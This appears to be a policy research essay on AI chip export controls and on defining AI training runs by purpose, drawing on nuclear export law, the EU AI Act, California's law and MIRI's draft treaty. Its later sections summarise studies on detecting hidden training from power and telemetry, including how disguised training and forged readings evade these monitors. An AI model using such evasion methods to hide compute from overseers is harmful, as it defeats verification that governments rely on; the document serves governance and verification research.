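Chipmakers have commercial reasons to keep the gaming and data-center markets apart, because data-center customers pay much more. Since 2017, Nvidia's license for its gaming-card software has barred most use in data centers. This makes the company's labels more believable than a letter written for a customs officer. But the ban also suggests that buyers were already putting gaming cards in data centers.

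The entry does not define a data center. The chip makers' trade association, SIA (2024), proposed "a facility that provides shared access to applications and data" through a complex network of computing and storage. It wanted to distinguish data centers with many customers from the smaller machines that run AI models close to their users. But this wording could leave out a site that a company builds to train its own models and shares with nobody. Some of the largest training sites are of this kind.

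BIS has reversed the burden of proof for factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Its 2025 text requires them to presume that an advanced logic chip is in the upper tier and designed or marketed for data centers. A data sheet from a designer that BIS has approved or authorized can overcome the presumption, but a statement from the end user alone cannot. A transistor count can also overcome it if the count is within the basic limit of 30 billion and the factory or an approved packaging company vouches for it.

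This is a sensible way to deal with a factory that, like SCOPE in Malaysia, does not know what its customer's product is for. The factory can estimate the transistor count from the chip's area and the production process. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS narrowed these options in November 2026 for designers it has neither approved nor authorized.

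### Chips built to the thresholds

Nvidia designed new products around the 2023 limits, as it had with the 2022 limits. The RTX 5090 D, a version of its top gaming card for China, has a TPP of 4,750, just under the 4,800 at which the exemption ends. The H20, a data-center chip for China, could not use the exemption, so it had to stay within the performance limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is below 3.2.

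The formula measures a chip's arithmetic performance but not its memory. Nvidia gave the H20 much less arithmetic capacity than the H100 but slightly faster memory, which matters a great deal for inference, or running a finished model. *The H20 Problem*, from the American policy institute IFP, describes the H20 as specialized for inference and 20 percent faster at it than the H100. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license after all, then agreed that summer to grant licenses.

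BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900, fall below both limits. An independent laboratory must check the technical capabilities of the chips in every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory can measure a chip's speed, but it would have no way to test whether the maker marketed the chip for data centers.

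### Gaming cards rebuilt for servers

In late 2023, Tom's Hardware and other technology sites reported that workshops in China were turning gaming cards into server cards by removing the processor and memory from RTX 4090s and soldering them onto new circuit boards. A gaming card has a bulky cooler that blows hot air inside the case. The rebuilt cards are thinner and push the air out at one end, so several fit side by side in a server. By 2025, sellers were offering rebuilt RTX 4090s with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount, which lets a card hold a larger model.

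Under the nuclear standard, these cards could well count as "prepared". A workshop that replaces a card's board, cooler and memory so that it will work in a server has changed it at least as much as the user changed the valve in the U.S. Department of Energy's example. But a rebuilt card could probably still run games, whereas the modified valve was useful only in an enrichment plant.

The chip entry does not contain the word "prepared", and it applies to the processor, which the workshop has not altered. Rebuilding does not change the processor's computing capacity or die area, so its total processing performance (TPP) and performance density stay the same. Whether 4A090, the entry for computers and circuit boards, covers an item depends on the control status of the chips on it.

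The workshop markets its cards for servers, and the note does not specify whose marketing counts. If any seller's marketing counted, one workshop in Shenzhen could end the exemption for every identical card worldwide. If only Nvidia's counted, a card would stay exempt no matter what a later owner did to it. It would be more reasonable to judge each card by how its current seller markets it. A rebuilt card sold for servers would then lose the exemption, while the same model sold in a games shop would keep it.

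Even this reading would have little effect inside China, because the original card has already left the United States and American officials cannot easily inspect a workshop there. The RTX 4090 was also already in the upper tier, with a TPP of about 5,280. Enforcement failed for that card, and a broader definition would not have helped.

Rebuilt cards also lack the fast direct connections that link H100s, so they are a poor choice for training a very large model across thousands of chips. They are better suited to inference and to fine-tuning smaller models.

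### Designing a chip for training

A narrower purpose test might control only chips designed for training and exempt those for inference, graphics or scientific computing. BIS showed some interest in such a test in 2023, when it asked for ways to cover "only" chips that raised concerns about training large AI systems.

Training and inference can use similar hardware because both consist mostly of multiply-accumulate steps. During training, a model makes a prediction, measures its error, works backward to find how each of its internal numbers should change, and updates them. Inference involves only the prediction step. Training requires more memory for intermediate results and fast connections for sharing updates between chips. Inference benefits from fast memory and can often use numbers with fewer bits.

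Graphics and scientific chips have more distinctive features. A gaming card has display outputs and circuits for tracing rays of light. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, which AI models rarely use. But BIS's formula does not distinguish scientific chips from AI chips, since a chip that performs 75 trillion operations a second at 64 bits also has a TPP of 4,800.

Some makers now sell separate chips for training and inference. In April 2026, Google announced two versions of its next AI processor, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. The division has not been reliable in the past, though. In April 2025, Google introduced an earlier chip, Ironwood, as its first designed specifically for inference, but by November it was recommending Ironwood for large-scale training as well. The name of Amazon's Trainium chips suggests training, but Amazon also uses them heavily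 for inference in Bedrock, its service for running models. If a rule depended on marketing, Google could have changed Ironwood's legal status by describing the chip differently.

Developers have also made inference part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to a problem, a program or another model grades them, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the best ones. Writing the answers is inference and can take up much of the computing time. IFP argues that this has made inference central to training, and that the H20 should therefore not be considered harmless. The argument is convincing, because a company could use inference chips to write the answers and training chips to do the updates in the same training run.

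Some other chips are much more clearly designed for inference. Groq, an American company, built its first processor around a small amount of very fast on-chip memory and sold it for running finished models. It performs 750 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, a TPP of 6,000, so it exceeds the upper threshold even though hardly anyone would choose it for training. A design test could exempt such a chip, but a company that needed inference for reinforcement learning could then buy it freely.

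In 2023, BIS also suggested exempting chips that were built so that they could not train large models. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could communicate freely with one another but would exchange no more than 1 gigabyte a second with anything outside the group. If two such groups were training a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes, a full set of updates would be 140 gigabytes and would take 140 seconds to send. Ordinary training methods share updates at every step, but researchers have developed methods that share them much less often, so the limit would slow large training runs but not prevent them.

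This would be a design test that an engineer could check, because the limit would be in the hardware. SIA opposed it, warning that foreign buyers would avoid American chips for fear of surveillance. That objection is stronger against chips that report their location or use than against a cap on connection speed, which requires no reporting.

### The exemption for gaming chips

Without the data-center note, BIS would have to apply the same limits to all chips. If it kept the present limits, it would control mid-range gaming cards such as the RTX 4070 Ti, which would also affect laptops and retailers. If it raised the minimum TPP to 4,800, exporters could ship the L4 anywhere in large numbers. The note lets BIS set a lower limit for products that buyers install by the thousand than for those they mostly install one at a time.

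Mislabeling a chip also does limited harm. The exemption covers only chips with a TPP below 4,800, less than a third of an H100's, so a maker could not use it to sell a more powerful data-center chip as a gaming chip. The centrifuge rules had no such limit, so a supplier that succeeded in passing off a rotor tube as a rocket casing could take even the best tube off the trigger list.

BIS wanted to avoid controlling more and more gaming chips, but its limit is fixed and the chips keep getting faster. The RTX 4090 was already over the limit of 4,800 when the note took effect, and the RTX 5090 is well over it. BIS will have to raise the limit from time to time or accept that more gaming cards will need its approval.

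SIA wanted to go further and exempt any chip that is sold from stock to the general public without restriction and that buyers can install themselves. This would be simple to apply, since an official could check whether shops sell the chip. But the exemption would have no upper limit on performance, and the workshops that rebuild gaming cards start with products of this kind.

The main argument for using numerical limits alone is that they treat identical chips the same way. Controlling the L4 but not the faster RTX 4070 Ti is hard to defend on technical grounds. A limit can also be chosen to fit a purpose, as the density figure for graphite is. Gaming cards do not use the stacked high-bandwidth memory found in most leading AI chips, so a limit on memory bandwidth could partly replace the data-center label. But relying on numbers is risky, as the H20 shows, because Nvidia improved the one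 property that BIS had left out. On balance, the present mix of the two tests seems better than either alone, provided that officials keep adjusting the numbers.

### Remote access

None of these tests helps when a chip stays in one country and its user is in another. A company in China can rent an H100 in Malaysia over the internet without importing anything. The 2023 rule dealt with part of this problem by requiring a license for chips going to any company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the company operated. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement still applied. But a Chinese company could still rent chips in a data center that someone else owned.

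BIS first addressed such rentals indirectly, through guidance that exporters might need a license if they knew a customer would use the chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, as Crowell & Moring explain. Its list of warning signs for exporters includes a cloud company that "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China. Under the January 2026 rule, applicants must also list remote users from China and seven other places.

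The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 controls rental directly. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a license if it knows that chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or about 758 H100s. Data centers that operate as a single networked system count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's computing across several of them.

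The rule still applies after a chip is sold. If a data center operator in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the threshold amount of computing power to a Chinese company, that change of use can itself require a license, even if the chips' current owner had no part in the original export. Operators that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

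Whether the rule applies to these rentals depends on where the customer is headquartered and how much computing power it can use at one time, not on whether it trains a model, runs one or simulates the weather. However, the rule covers only chips that fall under 3A090 and related entries. A data center could apparently install 2,600 RTX 5090 D cards, with a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000, and rent them to a Chinese company. The cards would remain exempt as long as nobody had designed or marketed them for data centers.

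A company's headquarters can be as hard to establish as a chip's purpose. In 2024, SIA asked BIS whether "headquarters" meant the place of incorporation or a broader set of connections, and whether an exporter could trust a customer's website. SIA preferred the place of incorporation because a seller can look it up. But a Chinese company can easily set up a subsidiary in Singapore, so BIS also counts the headquarters of the ultimate parent company. An operator that rents out chips by the hour therefore has to find out who owns each large customer and keep checking in case the owner changes.

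## Defining AI training runs by their purpose

The NPT applies the phrase "especially designed or prepared" to equipment. A training run is an activity, so an inspector cannot examine it as a physical object. It produces a model, which is a file of numbers called weights, and the same model can be used to write software, answer legal questions and tutor a child. A rule that licenses runs by purpose must therefore specify a feature of the run that a developer designs or prepares and that an official can examine.

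### What a developer designs

The training data is the easiest part of a run to examine. A company that has collected protein sequences totaling trillions of amino acids is plainly training a protein model, and an official can confirm this by sampling the files. An official can learn much less about a language model's purpose from its data, because developers use mostly the same web pages, books and code for a chatbot, a translator and a programming tool.

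Those models also share an objective, the score that training is meant to improve. Most language models are first trained to predict the next word. Reinforcement learning reveals more about the developer's purpose, because the developer has to write or choose a grader that rewards good answers. A grader that rewards a model for breaking into computers leaves little doubt about what the model is learning, although a company that tests its clients' security might write the same grader.

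The closest equivalent to a centrifuge drawing is the developer's specification for the model, including its size, its structure and the tests it should pass. An official could also ask how the developer plans to use the finished model, but that would turn the rule into an end-use test. That plan is the most direct evidence of purpose but also the easiest to change, because a company can sell the same weights to a new kind of customer without further training.

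### A trial clause

Suppose a government adopted this rule:

> A developer needs a license for any training run especially designed or prepared to produce either a general-purpose model whose abilities will be no more than a year behind the best available, or a model that will substantially help its users make weapons of mass destruction.

The first half of the trial clause adapts a definition from *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the leaders. The original definition is based on what a model can do, but the trial clause applies it to what the developer is trying to make so that officials can act before training starts.

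The nuclear terms "designed" and "prepared" fit some training runs well. A company designs a run when it sets one up from scratch, and it prepares one when it adapts somebody else's model, much as the user in the U.S. Department of Energy's example adapted an ordinary valve. A run intended to produce a frontier model would still need a license if it failed, just as a badly made rotor tube is still controlled.

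Small experiments are harder to classify. Before a large run, developers train many small models to choose its settings. Each experiment helps prepare the large run but produces a model too weak to meet the clause. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have the same trouble with component parts, which they still have not managed to define.

Because the clause tests intention, it also misses developers who train a more capable model than they planned. Centrifuges are built deliberately, but a new model can have abilities that its developer did not intend. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI capable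 enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and calls for an agreement "strong enough to prevent ASI from being made accidentally".

### Purpose and size in existing laws

The European Union's AI Act classifies finished products by their purpose and the largest general models by the computing power used to train them. An AI system can be high-risk if its intended purpose falls in a listed field, such as screening job applicants. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. The European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk category on 19 May 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Under the draft, regulators would also consider demonstrations and contracts, and a small-print disclaimer may count for little if the company markets the product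 for high-risk work, according to VinciWorks' *EU publishes landmark high-risk AI guidance*.

Like the American test for chips "designed or marketed" for data centers, this test relies on what sellers tell their customers. It would work less well for a training run, because when a run starts the developer has no product or customers for it, and perhaps no advertisement. An official would have only internal documents to read.

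The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider can contest the presumption with evidence of what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog. The Commission uses a lower figure, 10^23, to help identify general-purpose models, but it also considers the range of tasks a model can perform. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes an example of a model that exceeds the lower figure but is competent only at transcribing speech, so the Commission does not count it as general-purpose.

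An American executive order of October 2023, revoked by President Trump in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The limit was 10^23 FLOP for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, such as strings of DNA or protein. The type of data served as a stand-in for danger that officials could check without asking about the developer's intentions. But the word "primarily" left a gap. Suppose a developer trained a general model with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and biological sequences made up 5 percent of the training. The developer would have used 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP on biology, 12 times the biological limit, but the model would have fallen below the general limit and outside the biological one.

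California's law on frontier developers, signed in September 2025, combines a compute threshold with a design test. A frontier model must have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill with a threshold of $100 million in training costs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group of experts, describes useful thresholds as compromises between what ought to attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. Under the 2025 law, a frontier model must also be a foundation model, which the statute defines partly as one "designed for generality of output". Chatbots easily meet this test, since any company that uses 10^26 FLOP to train one wants it to be general. The test mainly excludes very large scientific models.

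### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues define a training run by what the computation does. It is any process that uses a search or learning method to optimize an AI's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Their draft treaty bans new runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Further training of models that predate the treaty is limited to 10^23 FLOP, because many of these models are already larger than the treaty would allow and their owners have published the weights.

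The draft's definition of AI chips starts with a design test, covering chips "designed primarily for AI computations". It then adds hardware designed for other purposes that users can effectively repurpose. The drafters concede in their notes that there is no clear line between AI chips and other chips, so the main rule depends on total computing capacity. Any connected group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility. At half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

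Purpose comes into the draft in two other places. In one, anyone who exceeds the limits without authorization "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Unlike the EU's presumption, this one cannot be contested. Inspectors would not have to argue about motives, but the presumption would also apply to a weather service that exceeded the limits because it miscounted its FLOP.

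Purpose also matters in a set of exemptions. The treaty's technical body may allow larger runs for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. A run's purpose can therefore exempt it from control, but no particular purpose is needed for control to apply. As with the American "catch and release" rule, the burden of proof falls on the developer.

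### Borrowing from the nuclear suppliers

Several proposals cite the nuclear export control groups, but mostly as a model for controlling hardware. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium and cites the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield names both that group and the Zangger Committee as analogues. He envisions a non-proliferation treaty for AI chips alongside domestic rules for training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

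These proposals borrow institutions from the nuclear suppliers but not their "especially designed or prepared" test. MIRI's draft comes closest, because its notes quote the phrase from the NPT as a precedent for restricting equipment exports by treaty. The draft's own limits on training do not use the phrase.

The comparison between nuclear and AI hardware has some merit. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares uranium enrichment with AI training, since each turns an input that is hard to produce into something much more dangerous. It notes that each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas very few companies make leading AI chips. But it finds no obvious nuclear parallel to publishing a model's weights. A government can still try to shut down a misused centrifuge, but it cannot recall weights that thousands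 of people have copied, so a control based on purpose would have to work before the developer released them.

### Three invented runs

The size of a run can be estimated with a simple formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the pieces of data that the model processes, such as parts of words. Making a prediction takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, one to multiply and one to add. Training also requires working backward to find how to change the parameters, which takes about 4 FLOP more. Running a finished model takes only the 2 FLOP for prediction.

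The first hypothetical run trains a general language model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Its developer wants to match the best models on sale. The run needs a license under the trial clause, falls under the EU presumption, and would exceed MIRI's limit, but it is below California's threshold. Suppose better methods let a competitor train an equally capable model a year later with a quarter of the compute, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU presumption would no longer apply, but the trial clause still would if the leading models had not moved more than a year ahead.

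The second run trains a scientific model with 50 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. If the tokens are weather measurements, the trial clause does not apply, because a weather model is neither a general model nor much help with weapons. If they are protein sequences, whether the clause applies depends on what the model will be able to design. The developer may want only new medicines, but some of the same knowledge could help someone design a toxin. It would therefore be a mistake for an official to exempt the run because its purpose is medical. Nuclear suppliers avoided that mistake when they extended their controls to centrifuges for medical isotopes.

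A FLOP threshold applies equally to the weather and protein models. Only a condition about data, like the one in the 2023 order, distinguishes them. Under MIRI's draft, both would need approval, though an exemption might make approval almost automatic for the weather model.

The third case is a fleet of chips that serves customers and also generates data for further training. Its 50-billion-parameter model originally took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Over a year the fleet writes 40 trillion tokens of answers. The company saves them, grades them, and trains the next version on the best 5 trillion. Those updates take 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The result depends on how much of the answer-writing counts as training:

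| What counts | Total FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Original training and updates | 7.5 × 10^24 | No |
| The same, plus writing the 5 trillion tokens used | 8.0 × 10^24 | No |
| The same, plus writing all 40 trillion tokens | 1.15 × 10^25 | Yes |

The EU Act's introductory text counts computing for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before release, such as generating artificial data. The FLOP total for this fleet therefore depends on the company's intentions. The computing used to generate an answer probably does not count if the company did it only because a customer asked, but it may count if the company also planned from the start to learn from the answer. Discarded answers are also hard to classify, because the company had to generate and grade them to find the best ones.

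The trial clause does no better, because it is too narrow or too broad depending on how "especially" is read. If the word means "solely", as the defendants in the Lachman case argued "specially" did, no answer written for a paying customer could be part of a training run. If the answers only need to be suitable for training, every company that keeps its chat logs is preparing a training run. MIRI's limit is simpler to apply here, because the updates alone use 15 times the compute it allows for further training of an existing model.

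### What inspectors could check

Under MIRI's draft, a developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must first give the treaty's technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the computing required. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and the technical body can ask for copies of the model during training. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices, which protects trade secrets but limits how closely outside experts can examine the evidence.

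A training run's code and data can rule out purposes more reliably than they can establish them. For example, a model trained only on weather maps will not become a chatbot. Training on most of the public internet, however, produces a model that could have many uses, and its code will not show which of them the developer intends.

To determine a training run's purpose, inspectors would have to read budgets, performance targets and records of internal tests. As in the Iraqi case, dated records would be better evidence than interviews. AI developers record code changes, chip reservations and test results, and it would be hard to fake all of these consistently. If a company repeatedly tested its "weather model" on biology exams, inspectors would have reason to question the model's stated purpose. But developers of general models test them on nearly everything, so inspectors could learn little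 about any one use from the same records.

Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared computation to check the declared result. This can confirm what the developer ran but does not show the purpose of the run. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, notes that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, and describes computing power as more promising to verify.

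### Telling training from inference

Researchers have made quick progress since 2025 on the narrower problem of whether an outsider can tell that a chip is training a model at all. Each stage of the training cycle draws power differently. When thousands of chips train together, they also pause at the same moments to exchange results.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a program to distinguish training from other work using nine readings that Nvidia chips already report once a second, including temperature, power and memory use. They built it from recordings of 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. It was right 98.2 percent of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work as training. If that rate held in a data center with 10,000 chips and no training, the program would wrongly flag about 300 chips at any given time.

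They then disguised training in 20 general ways and tested the program on each kind without first showing it examples of that kind. It caught at least 99.6 percent of the disguised runs that used several chips together. It caught 43 to 87 percent in the hardest cases, which ran on single chips and were disguised by someone who had studied an earlier version of the program. The method relies on genuine readings, so the chips would need protection to stop owners from forging the readings.

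An outside sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. Their program separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen before. The update stage was the clearest sign of training. The program detected three of four kinds of disguised training at least 99 percent of the time. It detected the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time, or at least 98 percent with an extra rule. The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent.

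A single power meter for a whole facility could avoid the need for a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates such a meter, which detects training by its cycle of power use. The cycle repeats about once a second and drifts over time. In five-minute samples, the meter detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of samples. Since a day has 288 such samples, a facility that was not training models would set off about three false alarms a day, so the paper also tests combining samples over longer periods. At a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand per run, the combined test caught 87 percent of runs within a day under the most effective disguise. That disguise nearly doubled the computing that a small model needed to learn the same amount.

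These results are encouraging, but the evidence for the facility meter comes entirely from simulations, and the current-probe study used one chip. Kimpson and colleagues also point out that their meter detects a regular schedule, which some kinds of inference and a chip's own power controls can also produce.

The latest of these studies, Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), tests instead whether a chip is doing only its declared work. A program learned what that work looks like, in this case generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle, and flagged anything else. On one H200 running a small model, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of samples of training, including disguised training, without having seen any examples of it. It wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of samples of declared text generation. In continuous use, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of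 training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

An alarm from this system means that the work was undeclared, but the work may have nothing to do with training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under IAEA safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. The system also depends on an honest initial recording. If the operator corrupts it, the monitor can miss training without any sign of trouble, so inspectors would have to witness the recording.

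In one of his tests, he ran a training program that discarded every update, so the model learned nothing. The monitor flagged it just as it flagged real training, because the chip had done nearly the same work. A sensor that cannot detect whether a run trained anything also cannot detect the run's purpose.

Sensors may be more useful for enforcing a FLOP threshold, which depends on how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) uses power readings to set an upper bound on the amount of hidden computing, whatever its type.

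### Reinforcement learning

Studies differ on how much of a reinforcement learning run is spent on inference, when the model writes answers to be graded. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that inference took 84 percent of the time for a model learning to code and 91 percent for one learning mathematics. The share rose above 95 percent when the limit per answer was 32,000 tokens or more. *SortedRL* (2026) gives an example in which inference used 70 percent of computing resources, and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that it took at least half of the training time for a small model on four chips. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the share varies with the model, the task and the design of the system.

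Writing the answers accounts for a much smaller share of the arithmetic than of the time. Writing a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and learning from it takes 6, so writing is a quarter of the total if the developer uses every answer once. Writing takes so long because the chip keeps waiting for data from memory. Measured in FLOP, the run would therefore be mostly training, while a sensor would record mostly inference.

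In reinforcement learning, developers increasingly use separate chips to write answers and to update the model, and run them in parallel, as *ReFlow* (2026) describes. A sensor on one of the answer-writing chips would correctly report inference, even though the chip was part of a training run. Comparing the chip's work with a declaration would not help much either, since writing answers for a grader probably looks like writing them for customers. Rahman and Tajdari do not include reinforcement learning in their categories of training run, so their error rates may not apply to it.

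Inspectors might still find the chips that update the model, and they could follow the data between those chips and the ones that write answers. MIRI's draft allows limits on the connections between chips, similar to the cap BIS suggested in 2023. Such limits would slow the updates far more than the answer-writing, which only requires sending out text and occasionally receiving new weights.

Controls may also need to consider the answers a model generates during training. Developers usually discard them after use, but *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats them as a record of what the model learned. If that record can replace the training that produced it, a rule that covers only weights and updates leaves out something valuable.

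Other developments further blur the line between training and inference. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points to agents that keep learning while they work, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable basis for rules. The developer would still know which answers it meant to learn from, so purpose may be the only remaining difference between the two activities. Purpose would then be more relevant to the definition, but it would still be hard to prove.

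### Efficiency and the case for purpose

A purpose test can still cover dangerous training runs as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their limit of 10^24 FLOP to become more capable, possibly much more capable, as methods and data improve. A compute limit that is safe when diplomats sign the treaty may be too high by the time the treaty takes effect.

Extra computing after training adds to the problem. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that a model trained below a threshold could match models above it if its owner uses much more computing power for each answer. A purpose clause could cover a training run below the threshold if the developer planned to use the model that way.

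Regulators can reply that lowering a computing limit is easier than proving intent. MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body change the limits immediately for 30 days in an emergency, after which the United States and China must agree. But a lower limit catches more harmless work. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a limit of 10^25 would have to fall to about 6 × 10^23 after four years, which is roughly the computing used to train the hypothetical weather model. Regulators would then need to know each run's purpose to exempt the harmless ones.

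This is a good argument for using purpose to exempt runs from control. It is a weaker argument for using purpose to bring runs under control, because a developer who wants to avoid a license has an incentive to describe a modest aim. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit runs by the abilities of the resulting model, but that nobody can confidently predict those in advance. Under a purpose clause, the developer would only have to state what it is aiming for, and a company that spends heavily on a run presumably has some idea. Still, an official who doubted the company's answer would have no independent forecast to compare it with.

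### Models with many uses

The main objection to a purpose test is that a general model has no single purpose. Its developer can truthfully say it is for tutoring, programming, answering medical questions and many other tasks, none of which involves making weapons. The second half of the trial clause would therefore almost never apply to such a model, even if it could greatly help someone make weapons.

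A defender of the test can answer that making a model general is itself a purpose, which is an assumption behind California's statute. The NPT partly supports this, because its test covers equipment for making reactor fuel as well as bomb material. A rule for AI could likewise cover runs designed to raise a model's general abilities, whatever the developer plans to use the model for.

The comparison with enrichment fails because AI training is more common and its results are harder to measure. Enrichment is a physical process that an engineer can recognize, and few people outside the nuclear industry have any reason to do it. Students, hobbyists and small companies all train general language models, most of them harmless. The trial clause excludes them by requiring abilities within a year of the best, but this makes a developer's license depend on forecasts of its own and its competitors'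 models. A size limit would be much easier to apply. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that writers increasingly see training thresholds as a useful first screen, but insufficient on their own.

A developer can also train a general model for tutoring and later sell it for cyberattacks, but the original run was still for tutoring. A regulator could require a new license for the new use, as the American rule on rented chips does when a data center changes its customers. That works while the developer keeps the weights on its own computers. Once it publishes them, other users can adapt the model for their own purposes with far less computing than the original run took.
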